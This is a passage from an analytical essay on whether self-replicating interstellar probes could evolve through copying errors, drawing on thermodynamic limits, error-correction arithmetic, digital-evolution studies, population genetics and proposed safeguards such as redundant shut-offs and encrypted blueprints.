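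Copying with error correction could not continue forever without energy, because correcting an error erases information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Taati (2021) proves in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* that a cellular automaton whose rule never erases information loses its stored pattern exponentially fast when subject to noise.

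Erasing information takes less energy as the universe cools, but only up to a point. If a constant vacuum energy drives the universe's accelerating expansion, space has a minimum temperature. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, give it as 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which the background radiation will reach in about a trillion years. They also argue that as long as a civilization still has temperature differences to use in the matter it controls, it gains nothing by waiting, since it can push unwanted entropy into that matter at any time. Their argument affects when a civilization should correct its errors, but the number of corrections it can make is finite either way.

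In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimate this energy supply by assuming that self-replicating machines collect it. The machines spread out in a shell at nearly the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam the energy home. About 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules eventually arrive, enough to erase 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits at the minimum temperature.

Probes would have more energy available if they used matter where they found it. The home store receives only 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, because most of the matter is too far away and the expansion of space weakens the radiation on the way. Using all the energy within the horizon would raise the limit to roughly 10¹²² bits. If every replication overwrites old memory with a genome-sized blueprint of 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, N cannot exceed about 10¹¹².

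The limit on redundancy is far too high to matter before then. With 27 copies of each bit, daily votes and Finnveden's raw error rate, about one vote in 2.5 billion has a flipped copy to correct. Each correction erases at least one bit, so 10¹²² erasures allow at most 2.5 × 10¹³¹ votes. The chance that even one of those votes goes wrong is about one in 10 trillion.

### Decaying matter and the fate of the universe

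The matter that stores the data may decay before the energy runs out. Sandberg and Armstrong call the instability of matter "the ultimate common-mode risk" because it would affect every backup. No experiment has detected proton decay, and according to Bennett and colleagues, the results show that protons last more than about 10²⁹ years.

Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, propose that gravity slowly turns all matter into radiation, even if protons are stable. They calculate that neutron stars last about 10⁶⁸ years and that an object's lifetime is proportional to its density to the power −3/2, so less dense objects last longer. A solid memory chip is about a hundred trillion times less dense than a neutron star, so by this rule it would last about 10⁸⁹ years.

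The universe may not last that long. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures, depending on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If dark energy grows stronger again, it may tear everything apart in a Big Rip. If it turns negative, everything collapses in a Big Crunch. If it fades towards zero but stays positive, neither happens. In a model from *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025), the universe collapses 33 billion years after it began, or about 19 billion years from now. Schilling calls a crunch a remote possibility in *Dark energy could be fading* (2026).

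The next table assumes 10²⁰ sites that each replace their probe every million years, for a total of 10¹⁴ copies a year. The last column gives the check length that keeps the total risk at one in a million, even if every blueprint arrives damaged.

| What stops the copying | Years from now | N | Check bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Crunch, in the model of Luu and colleagues | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 101 |
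| Proton decay, at the shortest lifetime still allowed | 10²⁹ | 10⁴³ | 163 |
| Gravitational decay of solid memory | 10⁸⁹ | 10¹⁰³ | 363 |
| No energy left for erasure | 10⁹⁸ | 10¹¹² | 392 |

The last row depends on dark energy staying constant. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that the evidence for change ranges from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova data used, and that one analysis finds none. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reports that the evidence for the acceleration itself has held up against a recent challenge.

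If dark energy does fade, the energy supply might last for ever. Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, assumes that the cosmic horizon's temperature sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Without a constant vacuum energy, the minimum heat per bit then falls as 1/t. Copying at a steady rate would still exhaust any finite supply, because the total energy needed grows as log t. But if the copying rate fell as 1/(log t)², the probes could make infinitely many copies with a finite amount of energy.

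Physicists disagree about whether any civilization could exploit this. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that the energy and information a civilization can recover are finite however the universe expands. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, find an exception in infinite universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions, where gravitational waves supply energy without end. This exception requires a universe without a cosmological constant, the constant vacuum energy in the standard model of cosmology.

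### What has to be true for "eventually"

Whether endless copying would mean endless errors depends on how much matter the probes can reach. If the expansion stops accelerating and space is infinite, they can keep reaching new matter and adding redundancy, so μₙ can fall fast enough to keep the total risk below ε. The strong claim is more plausible if the acceleration weakens forever without stopping. Reachable matter is then finite, but the energy needed for erasure keeps falling, which might still allow infinitely many copies. With stable matter and a constant raw error rate, errors would be certain. But the raw error rate might fall as the memory cooled, and if it fell fast enough, the sum in the first lemma would be finite.

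With a constant vacuum energy, copying stops after at most about 10¹¹² replications. An error with probability μ per copy will probably never happen if μ is much smaller than 10⁻¹¹². A 512-bit checksum, already in common use, lets a randomly damaged file through about once in 10¹⁵⁴ attempts. If it works as designed, the expected number of errors that get past it in the whole future of the reachable universe is about 10⁻⁴².

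## From a surviving error to a working variant

An error can pass every check and still have no lasting effect. Some errors are silent because they fall in spare memory or change a measurement by less than the machine tools can reproduce. Others are fatal because the new probe cannot complete a copy of itself. Others are harmful but don't spread. A probe whose refinery wastes half its ore replicates slowly, so faster probes will reach most of the unoccupied stars first.

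The viable fraction, v, excludes fatal errors and, strictly, silent ones too, although experimenters can't always tell a silent error from a harmless change. It includes the wasteful refinery, because a probe with that fault can still replicate and pass it on.

The table shows how λ, the expected number of viable variants, depends on v when μ is 10⁻⁹. Good codes achieve far lower error rates, but at a much lower rate there would be hardly any errors in a single galaxy.

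| Viable fraction, v | Galaxy, one probe per star (N = 10¹¹) | Galaxy, with replacements (N = 10¹⁵) | Reachable universe (N = 10²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ |

Since v can't exceed 1, λ can't exceed Nμ. Makers who trust their estimate of μ can therefore ignore v and plan as if every surviving error produced a working variant. The viable fraction matters most if the checks are worse than the makers believed.

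### Changes that need only one error

The formula for λ also gives the expected number of variants of a particular kind, if v is the share of surviving errors that produce that kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a dangerous kind in a comment under Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. In his example, nanobots keep copying themselves until a separate circuit shuts replication off, so a single error that disables the circuit could start exponential growth. Yudkowsky had listed the conditions for evolving complex structures, and Bostrom argued that a disaster may not need complex structures.

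The risk depends on how much of the blueprint the shut-off occupies. Suppose it takes up 1,000 bits of a genome-sized blueprint of 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, errors are equally likely to fall anywhere, and any error in those bits disables it. About one in every 12 million surviving errors then produces a runaway. With μ = 10⁻⁹, the expected number of runaways is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ for a survey of one galaxy and about 8,000 for the reachable universe.

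Makers can put some of the limits outside the blueprint. Ellery and Eiben propose that their lunar machines should depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth, because both are scarce on the Moon. A machine that lost its internal limit through a copying error would still run out of these elements. This would be hard to arrange for a probe at another star, where nobody controls the supplies.

### Changes that need several errors

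A probe that preyed on other probes would have to catch them and use their parts, and one flipped bit is unlikely to provide both abilities. To estimate how often such changes occur, let k be the number of errors needed and μ the chance of each one per replication. Using the overall residual error rate as μ overstates the risk, because that rate covers surviving errors of every kind.

If a probe with only some of the errors cannot replicate, all k must strike in the same copying. The chance of that is μ multiplied by itself k times, so the expected number of such events in the whole expansion is

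N × μᵏ

If probes with only some of the errors replicate normally, the errors can collect along a line of descent. Take a probe d copies from the first, and suppose that the errors have to come in a fixed order. The last one strikes in the probe's own copying, with probability μ. The other k − 1 struck in earlier copyings, and there are about dᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! ways to choose which. Each choice has probability μᵏ⁻¹. Over N replications, the expected number of probes that complete the set is therefore about

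N × μᵏ × dᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!

This approximation works while dμ is far below 1. If the errors can come in any order, the result is k! times as large.

The table applies both formulas to a survey of one galaxy, with N = 10¹¹ and μ = 10⁻⁹. It uses two depths, one for unhindered doubling and one for hops between neighbouring stars.

| Errors needed, k | All in the same copying | One at a time, d = 37 | One at a time, d = 20,000 |
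|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 10⁻³⁴ | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The same error rate that makes one-step changes almost certain gives a two-step change at most a 0.2 per cent chance. This limit is too high because it treats every probe as if it were at the end of the longest line of descent. Using the probes' average depth, which is the right measure for two-step changes, halves the limit to about 0.1 per cent.

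Replacing worn-out probes for 10 billion years raises both N and d. With N = 10¹⁵ and an average depth of 15,000, about 15 two-step changes would occur across the galaxy. The chance of a three-step change would still be below one in 1,000.

Makers can use this by adding a second shut-off, as long as no single fault can disable both. If each shut-off occupies 1,000 bits and the lines are 20,000 copies long, the expected number of runaways in the reachable universe falls from 8,000 to about 3 in 100 million. Each probe could also test both shut-offs before it builds anything, and stop if either has failed. A probe with one failed shut-off then has no descendants, so a runaway requires both to fail in the same copying. That brings the expected number below one in a trillion.

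The formulas assume that partly changed probes replicate as fast as the others. A partial change that helped a probe replicate would spread, making the later steps far more likely.

### Why an early error leaves many descendants

The number of probes that inherit an error depends on when the error occurs. *Historical Highlight* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) explains a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück relied on the same effect in bacteria. They grew small separate cultures of *E. coli* and exposed them to a virus. Many cultures had no resistant cells and a few had hundreds, whereas all should have had similar numbers if contact with the virus caused resistance. Resistance had arisen by chance before the virus arrived, and in those few cultures it had arisen early enough to leave a "jackpot" of resistant descendants.

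Probes that doubled unhindered would show the same pattern. After 37 rounds, an error from the first copying would be present in half of all probes, while an error from the last round would be present in only one. The share of errors with at least m descendants is about 1/m. This is the power-law tail that *Phenotypic delay in the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance* describes for bacterial cultures.

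Each round makes twice as many copies as the one before, so it has twice as many errors, but each error leaves half as many descendants. Every round therefore adds the same amount to the expected number of carriers. At μ = 10⁻⁹, that number is about 2,500. A typical expansion would have 500 or 600, because the first half a billion copies would probably contain no error. Rare expansions with a very early error raise the average.

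Makers should therefore inspect the first copies most carefully. The first ten rounds produce only about 1,000 probes, but perfect checks on them would remove more than a quarter of the expected carriers. This would also reduce the number of two-step changes, since every carrier of the first error is an opportunity for the second.

### Random changes to ordinary software

Nobody has a probe on which to measure v, so the evidence comes from other things that depend on coded instructions. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to 22 computer programs totalling more than 150,000 lines of code. Each change deleted, copied or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled version. They changed only code that the tests ran, because changes anywhere else would have passed automatically. On average, 36.8 per cent of the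 altered programs still passed all their tests. The lowest figure for any of the 22 original programs was 21.2 per cent.

Altered programs may pass because the tests are poor. *Software Entropy* (2026) argues that tests are too permissive if many variants close to the original program pass them. Schulte and colleagues had anticipated this objection and compared programs with very different tests.

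| Programs | Tests | Altered programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 10 tests that together run every instruction | 26.7% |
| Four benchmark programs | 1,608 to 13,494 tests each | 29.8% |
| Fourteen programs in everyday use | 5 to 360 tests each, many covering under half the code | 43.7% |
| One sorting program | Only that it compiles and runs without crashing | 84.8% |

Better tests lower the share but leave it above a quarter. The researchers also examined 35 altered versions of one sorting program by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly, but at least 29 behaved differently while running, for example by repeating a calculation or printing different spacing.

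Other studies also found that programs tolerate a good deal of interference. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) confirms the result in another language and identifies regions of code that tolerate changes especially well. *Correctness Attraction* (2016) reports experiments that disturbed values while a program was running. A sorting program disturbed at one point in its code still gave the right answer in 1,202 of 1,751 runs. These disturbances were temporary, so copies would not inherit them, but they help explain why lasting changes are often harmless too.

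The only test that counts towards v is whether the probe can replicate. Replication severely tests the mining and manufacturing software, since the probe has to build an entire factory, but it doesn't test the telescope, the reports to the makers, or the shut-off. Errors in those parts would pass, just as most changes to the sorting program did when nobody looked at its output.

The exact percentages don't apply to probes. Schulte and colleagues moved whole instructions around, whereas radiation flips bits, which may turn an instruction into one the processor cannot run. Still, if the makers wrote the blueprint like ordinary software, v could easily be 0.1 or more.

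### Programs that copy themselves

Avida, a research platform for digital evolution, is closer to a probe because its programs copy their own instructions. Copying errors produce variants, which compete for memory and processor time. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could replicate. Almost 96 per cent of these belong to 13 clusters of at least 14 programs each, in which every program can become another replicator through a change to one instruction. Only 20 of the 914 have no other replicator one change away. When the researchers let each of the 914 evolve separately, almost all gave rise to fitter descendants.

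In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (2017), Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues studied programs of 100 instructions and had to draw 1.5 billion at random to find 1,000 that could replicate. Programs with the same abilities could differ in all 100 instructions, so a long series of single changes can replace almost all of a program's instructions while it keeps working. But a single change was more likely to stop a program replicating if its abilities were more complex. A probe is far more complex than anything in Avida, which suggests a lower v.

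How a program copies itself also affects v. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) let self-copying programs emerge from random 32-byte strings. One design needs the whole string to copy itself, while another needs only a few bytes because it uses a single instruction that copies a block of memory. The researchers randomly changed one, four or eight bytes in 100 programs of each design. The compact design kept working significantly more often, presumably because most changes missed the few bytes it needs. An engineer who wants a low v should make replication depend on every byte.

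Some errors make later errors more common. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), certain Avida programs alter their offspring even when the computer copies perfectly, because their own copying routine is flawed. The equivalent in a probe would be an error that disables the checks. Later copies would pick up errors at the raw rate, about 12 per genome-sized blueprint at 10⁻⁹ per bit. A change that normally required two rare errors would need only one, although a line with so many errors might soon die out.

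A new ability may need only a few useful changes, but these can take a long time to arrive. In *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of simple logic gates that evolved by random rewiring. Each network began with one logical function and had to evolve its opposite, which never required more than four beneficial changes. But a network of 1,000 gates went through about 7,400 changes on average, most of them in connections that had no effect on the output. This total grew almost in proportion to the number of gates.

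That model also rewarded every partial success, which then spread through the whole population before the next change. With μ = 10⁻⁹, a survey of the galaxy would produce only about 100 surviving errors, scattered over different lines of descent.

All these digital replicators have less to do than a probe. The computer provides their bodies and energy, and Avida even has a built-in instruction for copying. A probe has to do everything from mining to launching a rocket, and an error in any of it could end its lineage. Digital organisms show that working variants can lie close together, but working probe designs are probably farther apart.

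### Citrate use in Lenski's bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment with twelve separate populations of *E. coli*. Their growth medium contains citrate, a carbon source that the species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), this took 15 years, and after 30 years none of the other eleven populations had done so.

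Each population of bacteria produces roughly 500 million new cells a day, so it had made about 2 × 10¹² cells by generation 31,500, which is 20 times the number of probes in a galaxy with one per star. If one cell in 1,000 acquires a new mutation, that comes to about 2 billion mutations. Only about 14 million single-letter changes are possible in the *E. coli* genome. If one of those had been enough, all twelve populations should have acquired it early on.

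A more likely explanation is that earlier mutations made citrate use possible. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* cites the experiment as an example of historical contingency, in which a mutation is beneficial only if certain others came first. Leon and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the full set of events leading to citrate use was still unknown.

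For probes, this is evidence that a change that takes several steps can be very rare even when errors are common and natural selection is strong. But one success in twelve populations is too little to estimate a rate, and the result applies only to citrate use. All twelve populations became better at growing on glucose. For a probe, losing its shut-off is more like those easier changes than like gaining the ability to use citrate.

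### Are designed machines isolated from other working designs?

Freitas and Merkle give a reason to expect v to be very low for an engineered replicator. Every living thing comes from a line of working ancestors that differed from one another by small random changes, so there are other working designs close to its own. Engineers reach a design by reasoning and can skip over large groups of designs that don't work. A random error changes a design in a very different way, so it is unlikely to produce another that works, let alone a better one. In a passage they quote, Yudkowsky says that human designs have "precise patterns that break easily".

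Freitas and Merkle also cite Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who thought mechanical replicators would be more brittle than organic ones. He concluded that making one capable of evolving would be a separate and difficult goal.

Software is a good test of this argument because people design it and computers can check it easily. If the argument is right, random changes should nearly always break software, but more than a third of the changes that Schulte and colleagues made did not. The researchers suggest that decades of editing and reuse have favoured code that tolerates changes. If so, the argument might still apply to a machine designed from scratch, but the makers of a probe would probably reuse a lot of old code.

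Descriptions of hardware also have slack. Suppose the blueprint stores lengths of up to 50 millimetres as 32-bit numbers, and a part still fits if its length is wrong by 0.01 millimetres. A flip in any of the last 20 bits changes the length by less than that, so over 60 per cent of single-bit errors in such numbers would do no harm. Makers can remove this slack by storing no more bits than they need.

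A weaker form of the argument fits the evidence better. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine may still work after a small change, but suggests that its overall architecture could still confine it to a limited range of designs. Schulte and colleagues applied 250 successive harmless changes to a sorting program, and all the resulting programs were still sorting programs.

The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each, without testing for the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed it. But a planted bug is a small fault in a program that otherwise works, so the repair may have been only one change away. The result therefore doesn't show that random errors could give a mining machine a new way of life.

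### Making the blueprint brittle on purpose

Isolation is more plausible as a design goal than as something that arises by default. Freitas and Merkle recommend storing a description of the finished parts and how they fit together instead of a list of building steps. An error early in a list of steps can alter everything that follows, which makes larger evolutionary changes possible. They also recommend replacing von Neumann's universal constructor, which can build any machine from instructions, with one that can make only what replication requires.

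Freitas and Merkle also warn that redundancy in the genome is thought to help replicators evolve. The redundancy that helps is a spare gene that can change while the original keeps working. Five stored copies of the blueprint do not provide this, because majority voting resets any copy that differs from the rest.

A further safeguard is to encrypt a replicator's instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles the entire decrypted text. Yudkowsky's post attributes this proposal to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The makers would have to choose the cipher carefully, because with some common ones a flipped bit in the encrypted file changes only one bit of the decrypted text. Each probe would also have to pass on the encrypted file itself, so that an error in the decrypted version would affect the probe being built but not its descendants.

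With the right cipher, a damaged blueprint decrypts to what is effectively a random string, so v is about the chance that random instructions describe a working probe. For Avida programs of eight instructions, the chance that a random program works is one in 230 million, equivalent to getting about 28 bits right. If a probe needed only 300 correct bits, far fewer than a real one would need, the chance would be about one in 10⁹⁰.

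In the comments on the post, one reader asked why a simple checksum would not be enough. Another replied that a machine with a damaged checksum routine might still work, whereas a machine with a damaged decryption routine could not read its own instructions. A third doubted that anyone would use encryption, because constant decryption would put a replicator at a disadvantage and its design could not adapt. This objection is weak for a probe, which might read its blueprint once a century and whose makers do not want it to adapt.

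Yudkowsky also asks whether anyone has audited the design against the mutations it is likely to suffer. Makers could do this by simulating probes built from randomly damaged blueprints. If none of n damaged blueprints yields a working probe, they can be 95 per cent confident that v is below about 3/n. A million simulations could therefore support a bound of 3 in a million. Performing the same test for a bound of 10⁻²⁰ would take 3 × 10²⁰ simulations, about three for every probe in an expansion through the reachable universe.

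## From one variant to sustained evolution

A viable variant begins as one probe among billions that follow the original design. For it to lead to evolution, its line must not die out by chance, and its descendants must take places that the original design would otherwise have held. New variants must then arise among those descendants and spread too. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) points out that a machine able to pass on mutations need not evolve. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, for example, could have passed on changes, but nothing in its simulated world would cause any.

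### The chance that a new variant survives

Suppose the number of probes stays constant, so that an ordinary probe leaves one successor on average. A variant with an advantage s leaves an average of 1 + s. If s is 0.01, a hundred such variants leave 101 successors on average, but any one of them may leave none. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance that a variant leaves none is e⁻¹·⁰¹, or about 36 per cent.

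The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to follow such a line in 1922. As *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains, he realised that the carriers of a mutation can be studied separately from everyone else while they are still rare. Let u be the chance that the line never dies out. The line ends only if the lines of all its successors end, and with a Poisson distribution this gives

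1 − u = e^(−(1 + s)u)

Taking logarithms of both sides, and assuming that u is small, turns this into u + u²/2 ≈ (1 + s)u. Dividing by u leaves

u ≈ 2s

A variant with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established, and otherwise it disappears. Biologists name this result after J. B. S. Haldane, who published it in 1927.

The general formula is 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of successors, which is about 1 in the Poisson case. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues proved it for a broad class of large populations of constant size in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2021). The variance could matter a lot for probes. If one probe in 100 sent out 100 successors and the other 99 sent none, ρ² would be 99, and a 1 per cent advantage would give a variant only a 0.02 per cent chance.

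The formula also needs s to be small, but not too small. Simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* follow the 2s line when s is small and drop below it as s grows. Solving the equation for u exactly gives 17.6 per cent for s = 0.1, and 80 per cent for a variant that leaves twice as many successors as the others. According to Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, a variant whose advantage is far below 1/N, where N is the size of the population, takes over with probability 1/N, the same as a variant with no advantage.

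A wave of probes is not a population of constant size, and growth makes survival easier. Czuppon and Traulsen (2018), in *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, quote a formula by Otto and Whitlock for a population of n individuals that grows at a rate r towards a maximum of K:

u ≈ 2sK(s + r)/(sK + rn)

When n equals K, the variant's chance of survival is again 2s. When n is far below K, the chance is about 2(s + r), so if s is 0.01 and the population grows by 10 per cent per generation, it is 22 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If probes doubled without hindrance and none failed, even a variant with no advantage would be certain to survive, but it would remain the same tiny share of the population as when it arose.

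### How many births one step takes

A successful step is a new variant that has an advantage and establishes itself. Each replication event yields a viable variant with probability μv, and a variant with advantage s establishes itself with probability 2s. The average number of births per successful step is therefore

1/(2sμv)

For this purpose, v must include only the errors that give the advantage. It is therefore smaller than the share of errors that leave a probe working, since many of those don't affect how fast the probe replicates.

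With s = 0.01 and μv = 10⁻²⁰, a successful step takes 5 × 10²¹ births, 50 billion times the 10¹¹ that a survey of the galaxy produces. Even if growth ensured that every such variant survived, a step would still take 10²⁰ births. The table gives the expected number of successful steps in four expansions, all with s = 0.01.

| μv | Births per step | Galaxy, one probe per star (10¹¹ births) | Galaxy, with replacements (10¹⁵) | Reachable universe (10²⁰) | Reachable universe, with replacements (10²⁴) |
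|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 | 20,000 | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.002 | 20 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 200 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The 200 steps in the last column are unlikely to lead to sustained evolution. Evolution builds one change on another, so the steps have to happen in the same line of descent. They would be scattered over about a billion galaxies, and the chance that any galaxy had two of them is about 1 in 50,000. In a galaxy where one step had occurred and production continued at 100,000 replacements a year, the next step would take 5 × 10¹⁶ years on average.

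An established variant also needs time to spread. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives this time as 2 ln(N)/s generations, which comes to 768 for a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000. For a 1 per cent advantage among 10¹¹ probes, it is about 5,000 generations, or 5 billion years if each probe lasts a million years.

Under this formula, a variant's successors can take any site in the population. If they can only reach the next star, 5 light years away, a variant that starts at the centre of the galaxy needs at least 10,000 generations, or 10 billion years, to reach the edge. Further steps can occur before then, anywhere the variant has already spread. But a variant confined to a thousandth of the galaxy has only a thousandth as many births in which a second step could occur.

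### Price's equation

Whether a variant's share grows depends on how many successors it leaves and on how faithfully they inherit the change. An equation by the population geneticist George Price combines the two. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* gives it in this form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a characteristic of each probe, w is the number of successors the probe leaves, and a bar marks an average. Δz is the average z of a probe's successors minus the probe's own z, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, and E is the average over all probes. *Price's equation made clear* describes the covariance as the effect of selection and groups everything else under transmission.

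Suppose 10 of 100 probes carry a variant. Let z be 1 for a carrier and 0 for any other probe, so that the mean, z̄, is the variant's share, 0.1. Carriers leave 1.1 successors on average and the others leave 1.

- The average number of successors, w̄, is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01.
- The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 0.11 − 1.01 × 0.1 = 0.009.
- If every successor inherits its parent's type, Δz is zero. The variant's share rises by 0.009/1.01, from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

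Suppose that one in ten of the carriers' successors receives a clean blueprint from a master copy. Δz is then −0.1 for carriers, and the transmission term is 0.1 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = −0.011. This outweighs the 0.009 from selection, so the variant's share falls to 9.8 per cent even though its carriers leave 10 per cent more successors than other probes. If every successor took its blueprint from the master, the variant would disappear in one generation.

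### Yudkowsky's argument about turnover

Yudkowsky uses the equation without the transmission term in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He argues that replication and competition for limited resources are not enough for evolution. Corporations compete, sometimes split off new ones and sometimes die, but a new corporation only loosely resembles its parent. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can never build up more than four generations' worth of change. DNA copies itself so accurately that one gene can spread over hundreds of generations before another gene that depends on it arises.

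Probes would inherit their blueprint even more faithfully than living things inherit DNA. That would help them keep useful changes but also make changes rare, and the covariance is small when nearly all probes are alike. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an assembly error that reproduces itself, such as a robot arm that leaves out one atom whenever it builds another arm. If the faulty machine copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, its speed advantage is about one part in 100 million.

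Such a small advantage would matter only after a vast number of generations, and Yudkowsky doubts that replicators would have that many, because they soon run out of material. The smallest assemblers considered earlier would use up a mass equal to Mercury's in about 136 doublings, or 38 hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling. In that time, the faulty machines would gain less than one part in a million on the others.

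After that, evolution requires deaths, because new replicators can appear only if old ones give up their material. Yudkowsky therefore measures generations by the fraction of the population that is newly made. He suggests that if replicators made of durable diamond consumed the Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. He concludes that selection can produce complex adaptations only if, over many rounds, large differences in characteristics stay correlated with large differences in reproduction, offspring inherit those characteristics accurately, and a good part of the population is newly born.

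The argument works well for a galaxy that probes fill by unhindered doubling. If a variant with a 1 per cent advantage arose in the first round, its numbers would grow by only 45 per cent relative to the original design in 37 rounds. If the probes then lasted indefinitely, selection would stop. The argument works less well for probes that hop between neighbouring stars, because their longest lines of descent run to 20,000 generations.

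### Outcomes that need little or no turnover

Bostrom's runaway, in which a single error disables the stop circuit, doesn't need this turnover. The variant has a huge advantage from the start, so it's likely to survive the first few rounds of copying, and it can do its damage while the material is being used up. Yudkowsky himself was frightened by the thought of machines that consumed the Earth and then did nothing interesting.

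Bostrom's comment gives another case, taken from the economist Robin Hanson. Colonisers who use up shared resources to travel faster might gain little in complexity, but they would eventually dominate the frontier even if they were very rare at the start.

A small difference in speed can have a large effect at a frontier. If one variant advances 1 per cent faster than the original probes, it gets slightly ahead and also spreads sideways, because it reaches empty stars before its neighbours do. This doesn't require any probe to stop working. On a nearly straight front, Pythagoras' theorem gives a sideways speed of about √(2s) times the wave's speed, where s is the variant's fractional speed advantage. For a 1 per cent advantage, that is about 14 per cent of the wave's speed. If the variant arose 10,000 light years from the edge of the galaxy, it would hold a stretch of the edge nearly 3,000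 light years wide by the time the front got there.

### Turnover from replacements and cannibalism

Yudkowsky's argument also weakens if the makers keep replacing worn-out probes, since every replacement is another birth. Replacement raised the expected number of steps in a galaxy from 2 to 20,000 at μv = 10⁻⁹, but made no practical difference at μv = 10⁻²⁰.

Those extra births allow selection only if probes compete for sites. If each probe builds exactly one successor at its own star, a variant can't spread, however good it is. The advantage s matters only if a neighbour can fill a site whose probe has failed or displace a probe that still works. Makers who want a permanent presence without evolution could therefore forbid probes to settle any star that already has a probe. An error that removed this rule would be dangerous, because the variant could spread to occupied stars.

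Turnover may also continue after the material runs out. In Ellery's runaway scenario, 10⁴⁷ probes consume the galaxy and then cannibalise each other. Each new probe then takes its material from an old one, which provides the deaths that Yudkowsky thought would be missing.

### An experiment in which evolution stalled

Even with constant turnover and heritable variation, a population may not keep improving. Hintze (2026) tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, using tiny language models, each with 10,761 adjustable numbers called weights. Each model generated a short program that copied the model's weights into an offspring and changed a few at random. The program also contained a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Models with better controllers left more offspring.

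Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled half of the blocks correctly. Its surviving descendants improved to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent and then stopped improving. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them. In 12 others, mutation stopped because almost every working model had acquired a change that made the computer skip the instruction to mutate. These models took over because none of their offspring had a fatal mutation.

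Another of Hintze's designs, which inherited a written program instead of weights, did adapt. It concentrated its variation in the 64 letters that controlled how it played the game, and after 107 rounds of selection it played perfectly. When the same process altered both the controller and the copying machinery, most changes that had any effect broke the copying. Evolution therefore depends on where changes fall as well as how often they occur.

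These models are far simpler than a probe, and Hintze selected them for a single task. But the pressure towards accurate copying should apply to probes too, because a variant that lost its error checks would produce many more defective offspring than one that kept them. Makers can't rely on this pressure to prevent a runaway, because a runaway probe may copy itself perfectly.

### Could predators overtake the wave?

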